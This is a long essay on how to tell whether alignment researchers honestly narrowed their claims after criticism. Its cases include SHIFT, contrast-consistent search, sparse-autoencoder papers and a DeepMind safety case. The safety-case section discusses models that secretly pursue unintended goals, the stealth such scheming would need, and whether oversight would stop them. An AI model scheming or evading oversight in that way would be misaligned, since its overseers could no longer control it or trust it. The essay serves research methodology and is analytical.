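| Title or abstract of the first version | Strong, since nearly every reader saw it |
| Companion post or talk from the same time | Fairly strong if explicit, though many readers of the paper will have missed it |
| Limitations paragraph | Moderate if it names the limit in dispute, weak if it is a general caution |
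| Private message disclosed later | Weak alone, since the sender chose what to disclose and the public never saw it |
| Nothing before the cutoff | None |

A single matching hedge proves little because long papers contain many hedges. Their writers warn that the method may not work on other models, data or languages, or at larger scale. If the method later fails a test, one of these warnings will probably fit the failure.

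Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether the team meant the narrow claim from the beginning. The reader guesses that a search would turn up a matching hedge with probability 0.9 if the team did mean it, and 0.6 if it did not. These numbers are only illustrative. Finding the hedge then raises the 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%.$$

A plain statement in the abstract is different. Even teams that mean a narrow claim often leave it out of the abstract, so the reader might put its probability at 0.5 if they meant it. But a team with bigger ambitions would hardly ever put it there, say with probability 0.05. Finding it gives

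$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 91\%.$$

With the same numbers, finding no matching hedge anywhere would lower the 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than finding one would make. Finding none in the abstract would lower it only to about 34%. Several hedges are stronger evidence than one, but by less than it appears, because a cautious writer hedges everything, so the hedges are not independent.

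### What Sam Marks had said earlier

Marks pointed to three earlier statements to show that he had never counted on a complete decomposition. They express a view he says he had long held, that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

The first was a forum comment in which Marks proposed using "vague understanding" to guess which parts of a model respond to a misleading cue, then using the rest of the model as a better classifier. The idea became SHIFT, the method he and his co-authors used to remove the gender bias. The second was a private message to Nanda, which Marks dates only to some time after the SHIFT paper came out. In it he said that he had wanted to see what was possible with small amounts of insight into a model's mechanisms, and that doing something useful with circuits that were not very informative "was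 the goal". In the third, from April 2024, he said a core thesis of his research was that a "shitty understanding of model cognition" may already be enough for safety applications.

The April statement came almost a year before DeepMind's negative results, and the forum comment is older still. Both are specific, and someone counting on a complete decomposition would have had little reason to write either, so they are much stronger evidence than a generic caveat. The private message is weaker evidence, but its recipient was on the other side of the argument and could have contradicted him.

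The narrow claim is missing from the abstract of the SHIFT paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote that their circuits "enable detailed understanding of unanticipated mechanisms". A reader who stopped at the abstract would have expected more than vague understanding. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a researcher can offer a detailed picture while believing that a rough one would do. The abstract also had six authors, and the thesis about rough understanding was Marks's own. So the record supports his account of what he personally expected well, but it doesn't show that readers of the paper had been told.

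The dates also have no bearing on whether the old view is right. In the same discussion, Marks acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words does well on the gender-bias task, and that this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a harder case, because its inventors stated some of its limits in the paper and some in a separate post, and left others unstated.

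Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were trying to find out what a language model knows without relying on what it writes. People who rate a model's answers can reward only what looks true to them, so a model may learn to repeat their mistakes. An ordinary linear probe for truth has a similar weakness, since somebody has to label the training examples as true or false. CCS trains a probe without those labels:

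1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". This is a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalise the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, by subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes".
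4. Train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.1$, the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.8, which would make both the statement and its negation probably true, it is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

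Training CCS does not determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues tested it using whichever reading was more accurate on the test data, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%. They disclosed this in one sentence and described in an appendix how one might avoid it.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The team also tried to mislead UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They added in a footnote that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the prefix may have worked just by being unfamiliar.

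### What Burns and his colleagues claimed in 2022

In the abstract, Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS can recover "diverse knowledge represented in large language models". They called this "an initial step" towards discovering what models know as distinct from what they say. In the introduction, they said CCS should work because truth has to be logically consistent, and few other features in a model are likely to be.

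The main limitations listed in the CCS paper are that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether a text is true, and that nobody had tested it on a model that was lying. The limitations section does not warn that the probe might pick up somebody else's opinion, or something unrelated to truth. The paper discusses elsewhere in what sense CCS was finding "truth" features, but the experiments that follow are mostly reassuring.

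Burns was much more explicit in a companion post from the same month, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). He listed things he did *not* think the paper showed, including that the method could detect deception, could recover superhuman knowledge, was ready for real applications, and could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, "in either current or future language models".

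He also explained that he was still hopeful because he expected a future model to consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as what it believes and what a human would say. Researchers could then find them all and work out which was which. He imagined this would take one to three bits of extra information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would probably not change much.

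### What the critics found

Criticism began the same month the paper and the companion post appeared. In *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, Huben (2022) complained that the headline gain of four percentage points was too small. He also suggested that there could be many truth-like features, because language models can play many roles. The best-known refutation came out in December 2023, so a cutoff set at that date would be a year late.

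That refutation came from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2023 paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* began with a short proof. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two numbers always add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found knowledge.

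The proof leaves open whether training would ever produce such a probe, so the team ran experiments. In one, they asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead.

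In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion, again randomly chosen, of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers on texts about companies but did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a standard method that finds the direction in which activations vary most, without using logical consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Burns and colleagues had already reported similar evidence in the original paper, where two clustering methods on the same contrast pairs got 69.2% and 69.8%, or about 97–98% of the accuracy of CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model. In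 May 2023 Scott Emmons took it as a sign that the accuracy of CCS comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss.

### Which limits came first

An early statement protects its author only against the criticism that it covers. For CCS, the record looks like this:

| Later finding | What Burns or his colleagues had said in December 2022 |
|---|---|
| Probes report Alice's opinion | Burns wrote in the post that the paper did not show CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. The paper has no such warning. |
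| Probes report "Banana" or "Shed" | No matching warning. They had argued that few other features would be consistent in the same way. |
| Consistency adds little | They had reported the clustering results but credited consistency. |
| Accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt | Burns wrote in the post that the method was unfinished. In the abstract, they had claimed that CCS halves prompt sensitivity compared with asking the model directly. |

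It is fair to answer the Alice result with "Burns said from the start that CCS might find other people's beliefs", at least when speaking to readers of the post. The same answer to the banana result would be wrong, because Burns had warned about rival *truth-like* features, and the last word of a prompt isn't one.

Even the Alice result may not fit his warning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probe tracks her opinion. It may only respond to whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. If so, the probe has found another feature unrelated to belief, which the earlier warning does not cover.

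A later reviewer, commenting under the companion post, took a similar view, praising Burns for setting out what the paper does and does not show but pointing out that he had discussed the problem of other features only in the post. Another commenter thought many people had dramatically overrated the results.

None of this shows that Burns retreated. He published his main caveats a year before the refutation, and Farquhar and colleagues thank him for commenting on their drafts. They also respond directly to his prediction, arguing that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, so there may be far more than a few truth-like features.

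Researchers building on CCS have since treated the problem as real. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the point that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge, and calls the idea that it is knowledge "an implicit assumption of the original CCS method". This fits the dating above, since an implicit assumption is one that nobody had flagged as a limit.

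By 2025 Burns had moved on to a different algorithm. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns and Marks, describes a way to draw skills out of a pretrained model without human labels. It reports that the method matches training on human labels for common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. Because this evidence is for a new method, it doesn't support the claims made for CCS. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* still raises the old objection, citing the DeepMind result and warning that most methods of this kind are likely to have trouble with prominent features other than truth.

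### Predictions made before the paper

Searching for old statements is slow, and the result depends on what people happened to write down. Outsiders can make this easier by recording their expectations before a paper comes out. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper recorded ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The list is reproduced in a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared later that month, Casper judged that the first three had come true.

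| Prediction | Probability | Came true | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Removing unforeseen abilities by running the model through its SAE | 20% | No | −0.20 |
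| Fixing a harmful behaviour found in the SAE's training data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Fixing a flaw absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies by their reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Arbitrary edits to the model that nobody had picked for convenience | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Casper's rule gives the paper $1 - p$ points for doing each thing he had given probability $p$, and $-p$ points for not doing it. The total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, here 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. A negative score means the paper did less than he expected. Casper concluded that it had underperformed, and went on to accuse Anthropic of overselling the work.

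The score is weaker evidence than it looks. If Casper's probabilities were right and the ten items independent, scores would average zero with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so −0.74 is an ordinary result. The actual outcome, in which the three likely items came true and the rest failed, was also the most likely one, at about 25%. One more success would have made the score +0.26. A critic can also lower the score just by starting with higher probabilities.

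The list of predictions is more useful than the total score. Before seeing the paper, Casper separated demonstrations, which he expected, from experiments showing that SAEs can compete with other techniques, which he mostly did not expect, so he didn't invent that standard after reading the results. But he chose and scored the items himself, and Anthropic had promised none of them. If a prediction failed, the paper fell short of his expectations, not of a claim Anthropic had made.

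The market question removed part of this problem by giving everyone another year. For it to resolve as "Yes", researchers had to publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator presumed they had not, allowed a few days for objections, and resolved it as "No" on 2 June.

### What medicine has and alignment research lacks

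Medicine has a more formal way of checking. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot measure twenty and report only the flattering ones. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had registered. For six weeks, he and his colleagues compared every trial in five leading medical journals with its protocol or registry entry, and they published the results in 2019.

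Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring the additions. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

A second paper by Goldacre and colleagues analysed the trial authors' replies. Many defended themselves in ways that conflicted with the reporting guidelines their journals endorsed. Some thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had begun, some made incorrect statements about the registries, and some did not recognise that they had to report a change of outcome in the published paper. The guidelines allow researchers to change an outcome only if they declare the change and give a reason, which makes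 it an open concession rather than a silent retreat.

COMPare could be this precise because it had a dated document to check each trial against. But only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, so the team had to rely on registry entries for the rest.

Alignment researchers have no common registry of planned studies, and most of their papers have no primary outcome chosen in advance. An experiment on a language model may take an afternoon, so a team can run dozens before deciding which one the paper is about. Many important claims also appear in preprints and blog posts, where no editor has to respond to letters disputing them.

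A registry alone would not have settled the argument over CCS. To register an outcome, Burns and colleagues would have needed a test that separates what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns wrote in his companion post that the lack of good evaluations was the bottleneck, both for recovering superhuman knowledge and for detecting deception.

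## Comparing the abstract with the body of the paper

Dates cannot settle a dispute when a team made both claims in the same paper, the broad one in the abstract and the narrow one on page nine. A critic quotes the abstract, the team quotes page nine, and both quotations are accurate. In such a case, compare the headline text (title, abstract, introduction, main figure and announcements) with the results that have to support it:

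1. Copy out every claim in the headline text, one per line. Split any sentence that makes two claims.
2. For each claim, find the experiment, table or proof that carries it. If the claim rests on an earlier paper, look there. If nothing carries it, write "none".
3. Describe that result in a sentence of your own, without looking at the headline.
4. Compare the two on scope, strength, cause and comparison.
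5. Write down where the nearest qualification is. It may be in the same sentence, on the same page or in an appendix.

*Scope* covers the models, data and tasks. *Strength* covers the size of the effect and how sure the researchers are of it. *Cause* is their explanation of why the method works. For example, Burns and colleagues attributed the success of CCS to logical consistency, although clustering that didn't use consistency did almost as well. *Comparison* covers the baselines the method is measured against.

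Suppose the team with the medical monitor had written in its abstract, "Our monitor detects harmful medical advice in language models by reading what they know about medicine." The comparison might look like this:

| | Abstract | Result in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Language models" | One model, asked about drug doses |
| Strength | "Detects" | Flags 80% of harmful answers |
| Cause | "By reading what they know about medicine" | No experiment rules out a reaction to alarming words |
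| Comparison | None | Random guessing |

An abstract has to leave things out, so a difference from the body is not automatically a fault. A useful test is to rewrite the headline claim to fit the result, then ask whether anyone who relied on the original would have acted differently. "Detects most harmful answers about drug doses in one model" takes no more words than the team's sentence, and a hospital that uses another model would want to know about that limit. The missing experiment on the cause matters even more, because without it the monitor may only be reacting to alarming words, which the free word list already does.

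### The NeurIPS checklist

Machine-learning researchers already have a standard for this comparison. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist, and the first question about the paper is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". NeurIPS (2022) tells authors to claim only as much generality as their results can be expected to have, and to include important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction, next to the contributions. Authors may mention a goal as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached it.

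NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* (2026) still includes the question, and authors who answer "yes" now have to point to the relevant sections of the paper. This is close to step 2 above, except that the authors do it themselves. But authors who have overstated a result may well believe their own abstract. Much alignment research also appears on company websites and forums, where nobody has to fill in the checklist.

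The rule about goals is useful for alignment papers, which often open with the danger that motivates them. The team with the monitor may write that it hopes to protect patients one day, as long as readers can distinguish that hope from what the team has done.

### Why a limit in the abstract counts for more

An important limit that appears only in the body is in the wrong place by the NeurIPS standard. It still shows that the team did not invent the limit after the failed test. It is a much weaker defense against the complaint that they misled people, because anyone who read only the abstract could not have known about the limit. The team chose what to put in the abstract, and if they understood the limit well enough to write a paragraph about it, they could have mentioned it there briefly.

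Thelwall (2026) points out in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* that copyright and paywalls sometimes prevent language models from reading more of a paper than its abstract. Someone who asks a chatbot about such a paper may hear the claim without its caveats.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested whether "spin" in an abstract changes how clinicians judge a treatment. Spin is writing that makes a treatment look beneficial although the trial found no statistically significant effect on its main outcome. They rewrote published abstracts to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the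 treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

That is a modest effect, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The same clinicians rated the trial 0.59 points *less* rigorous and were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still viewed the treatment more favorably. They were professionals reading about their own field, whereas funders and journalists reading about interpretability have less knowledge with which to judge the claims, though the size of the effect may differ for them.

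### How common mismatches are

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest recent count of how broadly abstracts state their conclusions. It draws on a search of an academic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 results, 18,574 passed the filter for papers that evaluate such models, in fields like medicine, law, coding and education. After a statistical correction registered in advance, the paper estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Without the correction, the odds of such a claim rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which would take a share of 40% to about 45% in a year.

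Gringras and Salahshoor invent an example in which a study gives GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, plain prompts with no tools or web search, and concludes in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. A clinician could reasonably believe this from the abstract, but better models may do well. The models in the median paper were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. This is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 746 papers with a stated evaluation date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They give both figures in their abstract.

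They did not check whether any of the abstracts were wrong, since a better model might fail at the same task. They also don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Many readers will take the word "misrepresentation" in their subtitle as an accusation, but they explain in a first-page footnote that they mean a pattern across the literature, not dishonesty by individuals. The headline claim therefore has a narrower meaning that is given only in a footnote, although the footnote is on the same page.

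In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores claims for overstatement. They call a claim overstated when its wording goes beyond what the paper's evidence supports, for example because the experiments were too limited or the authors generalised too far. They collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions. Eight language models then selected evidence for each claim from the body of the paper and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

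The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review. Adding a review raised the average score by only 0.028, so the reviews made the models slightly more critical but rarely changed their judgments.

To check the scores, two people with PhD-level knowledge of the field rated 30 of the claims. Agreement between the models and the people was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Thirty claims is also a small sample, and the dataset excludes papers to which reviewers gave different overall scores. The tool could help a reader find sentences worth checking, but a high score alone would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

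Thelwall gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and had it rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. He didn't assess whether the evidence supported the claims. He got complete scores for about 14,000 articles. In six journals, including those on electronics, healthcare and molecules, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections. In some journals, the claim was strongest in the conclusion rather than the abstract.

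A single model gave all three scores in one answer after reading the whole article, so the scores may partly reflect a general expectation that authors are more careful in discussions. Thelwall did not compare them with human readers' scores because he wanted to know how a language model would understand the text. His study therefore supports looking for caveats in the discussion, but does not show how much bolder an abstract would seem to a person.

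None of these studies focused on alignment papers. But if about half of the abstracts in a large related literature overgeneralise, one more that does so tells us little about its authors' character, because they may only be writing the way others around them write.

### DeepMind's safety case

Mismatches can also occur between two parts of the headline text. A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, includes one that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

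The argument has two parts. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Second, tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these. If both parts are true, the model cannot cause severe harm.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, list several differences between the claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram and the rest of the paper:

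| | Top of the diagram | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | "Severe harm" | Often "severe harm via scheming" |
| System | "AI model X in deployment Y" | Specific models, in a loosely defined internal deployment |
| Certainty | "Could not" | "Almost certainly incapable", in the abstract |

The missing words "via scheming" change what has to be shown. A scheming model has to hide what it is doing, so it plausibly needs stealth, but an accident does not. The reviewers give the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone scheming, and may have cost the United Kingdom alone $2 billion or more. The outage is therefore strong evidence against the claim that severe harm requires stealth, but much weaker evidence against the claim that severe harm *via scheming* requires it.

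It also affects the narrower version. If one change that gets through ordinary checks can do so much damage, a scheming model might need to hide only once. The reviewers' other example illustrates the same point. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying bad code. That is less than the $1 billion in losses that the reviewers adopted as a threshold for severe harm because DeepMind had not given one.

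Before they began, the reviewers asked DeepMind what the diagram's top claim was intended to mean. They believe DeepMind's researchers made the claim broad on purpose, rather than leaving out two words by accident, because the researchers assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned and whether or not it was scheming.

If that is right, the larger difference is over whether the model would be stopped by its own lack of certain abilities or by oversight. The first claim depends on tests of the model, and the second on evidence about the oversight. According to Barrett and colleagues, the paper supports the oversight claim with little more than a short comparison to human employees, whom company oversight has usually prevented from doing serious damage. The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model does badly on the specific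 stealth tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

DeepMind has a fair defence on some of these points. A reader would expect someone to fill in the placeholders "model X" and "deployment Y" before relying on the argument. The reviewers also held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests.

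Nobody at DeepMind has retreated here. But suppose a critic raises the CrowdStrike outage and someone replies that the case was only ever about scheming. The repeated wording in the text would support that reply, but the diagram would contradict it if it was deliberately broad. Saying openly that the diagram was too broad would be more accurate.

### Casper's charge against Anthropic

When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out in May 2024, Stephen Casper scored it against his predictions. He also accused Anthropic's researchers of making "Motte and Bailey claims" that oversold their work, and quoted three sentences. He linked the way Anthropic presents its research to a policy memo that had called the black-box problem solved.

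*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) supports the first sentence, which concerns earlier work. The other two sentences describe key results from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

| Casper's quotation | What the researchers wrote elsewhere | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs "could recover monosemantic features from a small one-layer transformer" | "Relatively interpretable features", more monosemantic than neurons | Strength, comparison |
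| "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" | Random features were more interpretable on average than random neurons, in the middle layer of one model | Scope, comparison |
| The features are "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references" | "Many features" are multilingual and multimodal, and features "often" respond to both abstract and concrete examples | Strength |

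The second sentence has the most elaborate evidence. The researchers began with four features chosen for being easy to interpret, and said that these were not representative. They left stronger claims, such as that most features are interpretable, to a later section. There they had a language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and tested how well each explanation predicted the feature's or neuron's values on new text. The features did significantly better on average. The researchers also checked that the SAE features did not just duplicate neurons. For 82% of the features they examined, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

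This answers part of Casper's complaint that Anthropic relied on cherry-picked examples. But neurons are hard to interpret, so features could be more interpretable than neurons even if many features were still obscure.

Templeton and colleagues also explain that they measured *specificity*, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. *Sensitivity*, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, was harder for them to measure. For example, a feature that fired on one mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in ten, and on nothing else, would have perfect specificity but poor sensitivity. As a basic check of sensitivity, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Anyone hoping to use a feature as an alarm needs both, but would not learn from the key results that the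 researchers had mostly measured only specificity.

People defended Anthropic by citing the limitations section, where Templeton and colleagues admit that their set of features is far from complete. They add that their training objective is only a stand-in for interpretability, and that "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic claimed to have solved interpretability, and Casper readily agreed that its researchers do a good job of noting how much remains to be done.

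It is a poor answer to his three quotations. None of them is a claim that the set of features is complete, and the doubt about the training objective mostly affects a different key result, the one about using scaling laws to guide training. No limitation in that part of the section narrows "the resulting features are highly abstract" to "many of them are".

A stronger defence is that, in ordinary English, a general statement can be true without holding in most cases. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes do not, and "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features" can be true in the same way. On that reading, the evidence supports all three sentences. For the small model, Bricken and colleagues had argued that the typical feature is interpretable, so the first sentence claims less than they thought they had shown. In the body, the researchers also compared some of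 their features with linear probes built from the same few examples they had used to find each feature. They could not interpret any of the probes and could seldom steer with them. A team set on overselling could have put that result at the top of the paper, but the researchers reported it in the body and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether this advantage matters in practice.

Templeton and colleagues also state their cautions about safety in the opening paragraphs of the version that Anthropic published on its website in May 2024. They warn readers against making too much of features for deception or power-seeking, and call the research "very preliminary".

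The abstract of the version posted to arXiv in May 2026 cannot be used to defend the paper against Casper's complaint because, judging by the two versions, it was added two years after he made it. It ends by admitting that the set of features is incomplete and that the researchers lack rigorous ways to evaluate it, and an abstract is the right place for that admission. But the 2024 web version begins directly with the sentence about "eight months ago", which is the first line after the abstract in the arXiv version. The arXiv version still has 21 May 2024 under its title, so someone who found only that version could easily quote the abstract as a caution that Casper had ignored.

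The same abstract mentions SAEs with "up to 34 million features". In the body, the researchers report that roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That still leaves about 12 million, and some of the dead features may just be very rare.

Casper's term also does not fit what he was describing. He published the charge on the day the paper came out, before anyone at Anthropic could have retreated from a claim under criticism. At most, three sentences could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That resembles Boudry's built-in defence, in which loose wording protects a claim from the start, but people also normally summarise research this way. "Overstated" would have been a fairer description, and it is hard to dispute for the third sentence. The researchers had written "many features" in their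 introduction, and one more word in the key result would have made it match.

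## Checking whether the new limit has a reason and makes predictions

A narrow claim leaves out some cases that the broad claim covered. A team can state this limit openly, even in the abstract, and the limit can still have little value, because anyone can defend a claim by excluding the cases where it failed.

Suppose most of the harmful answers that the medical monitor missed were about children. The team could now say that the monitor works for adult medicine, but this fits the test only because the team drew the limit around the failures. Alternatively, the team might find that the missed answers were short, and that the activations carry no clear signal until the model has written about 50 words. The team could then limit its claim to long answers. This limit would explain the failures, since the model happened to answer parents briefly. It also implies that the monitor should miss short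 answers about adults and catch long ones about children, which a hospital could check on answers that nobody has tested.

### Lakatos, Popper and Meehl

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, sorted the ways in which mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His main case is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces, then

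$$V - E + F = 2.$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with bevelled sides gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a small cube standing on the middle of one face of a larger cube gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

| Response | What a defender of the formula says |
|---|---|
| Monster-barring | A picture frame is not a real polyhedron. |
| Exception-barring, piece by piece | The formula holds for all polyhedra without a hole through them. |
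| Exception-barring by strategic withdrawal | The formula holds for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. |
| Lemma-incorporation | The formula holds for every polyhedron on which the steps of the proof work. |

Monster-barring changes the meaning of a word to keep the formula true, much like Flew's "no true Scotsman". Campbell, in *Grappling with Monsters*, calls it the most common defence. Excluding counterexamples one at a time is more honest, but ruling out the frame because of its hole still leaves the cube on a cube, which has no hole through it and also breaks the formula. Restricting the formula to convex solids is safe but gives up too much. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet its 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces satisfy the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

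Lemma-incorporation means finding the assumption in the proof that failed and writing it into the theorem. In the proof Lakatos discusses, you remove one face, stretch the rest of the surface flat, and cut it into triangles. You can't stretch a picture frame flat this way because it has a hole. Cutting an ordinary face along a diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. But in the cube on a cube, the face around the small cube is a ring, and a line from the inside of the ring to the outside adds an edge without adding a face. Writing both assumptions into the theorem excludes the two counterexamples and keeps the L-shaped block, even though nobody used that block to decide where the limit should go.

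*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a passage in which one of Lakatos's steps, after finding the better theorem, is to check the accepted consequences of the now-refuted conjecture. For the monitor, these would include any decision a hospital made because it believed the broad claim.

Karl Popper had a similar rule for empirical science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He accepted a change to a failing theory only if it made the theory more testable, and objected to ad hoc changes, which save a theory without adding anything to check. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. Saying that Newton's laws hold for every planet except Uranus would have been ad hoc. Astronomers instead proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune close to that position. They later proposed another planet to explain why Mercury's orbit was also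 slightly off. That planet does not exist, but the proposal still met Popper's rule, because people could look for the planet and fail to find it.

Some interpretability researchers already hold themselves to this standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that explains a network by its internal causes.

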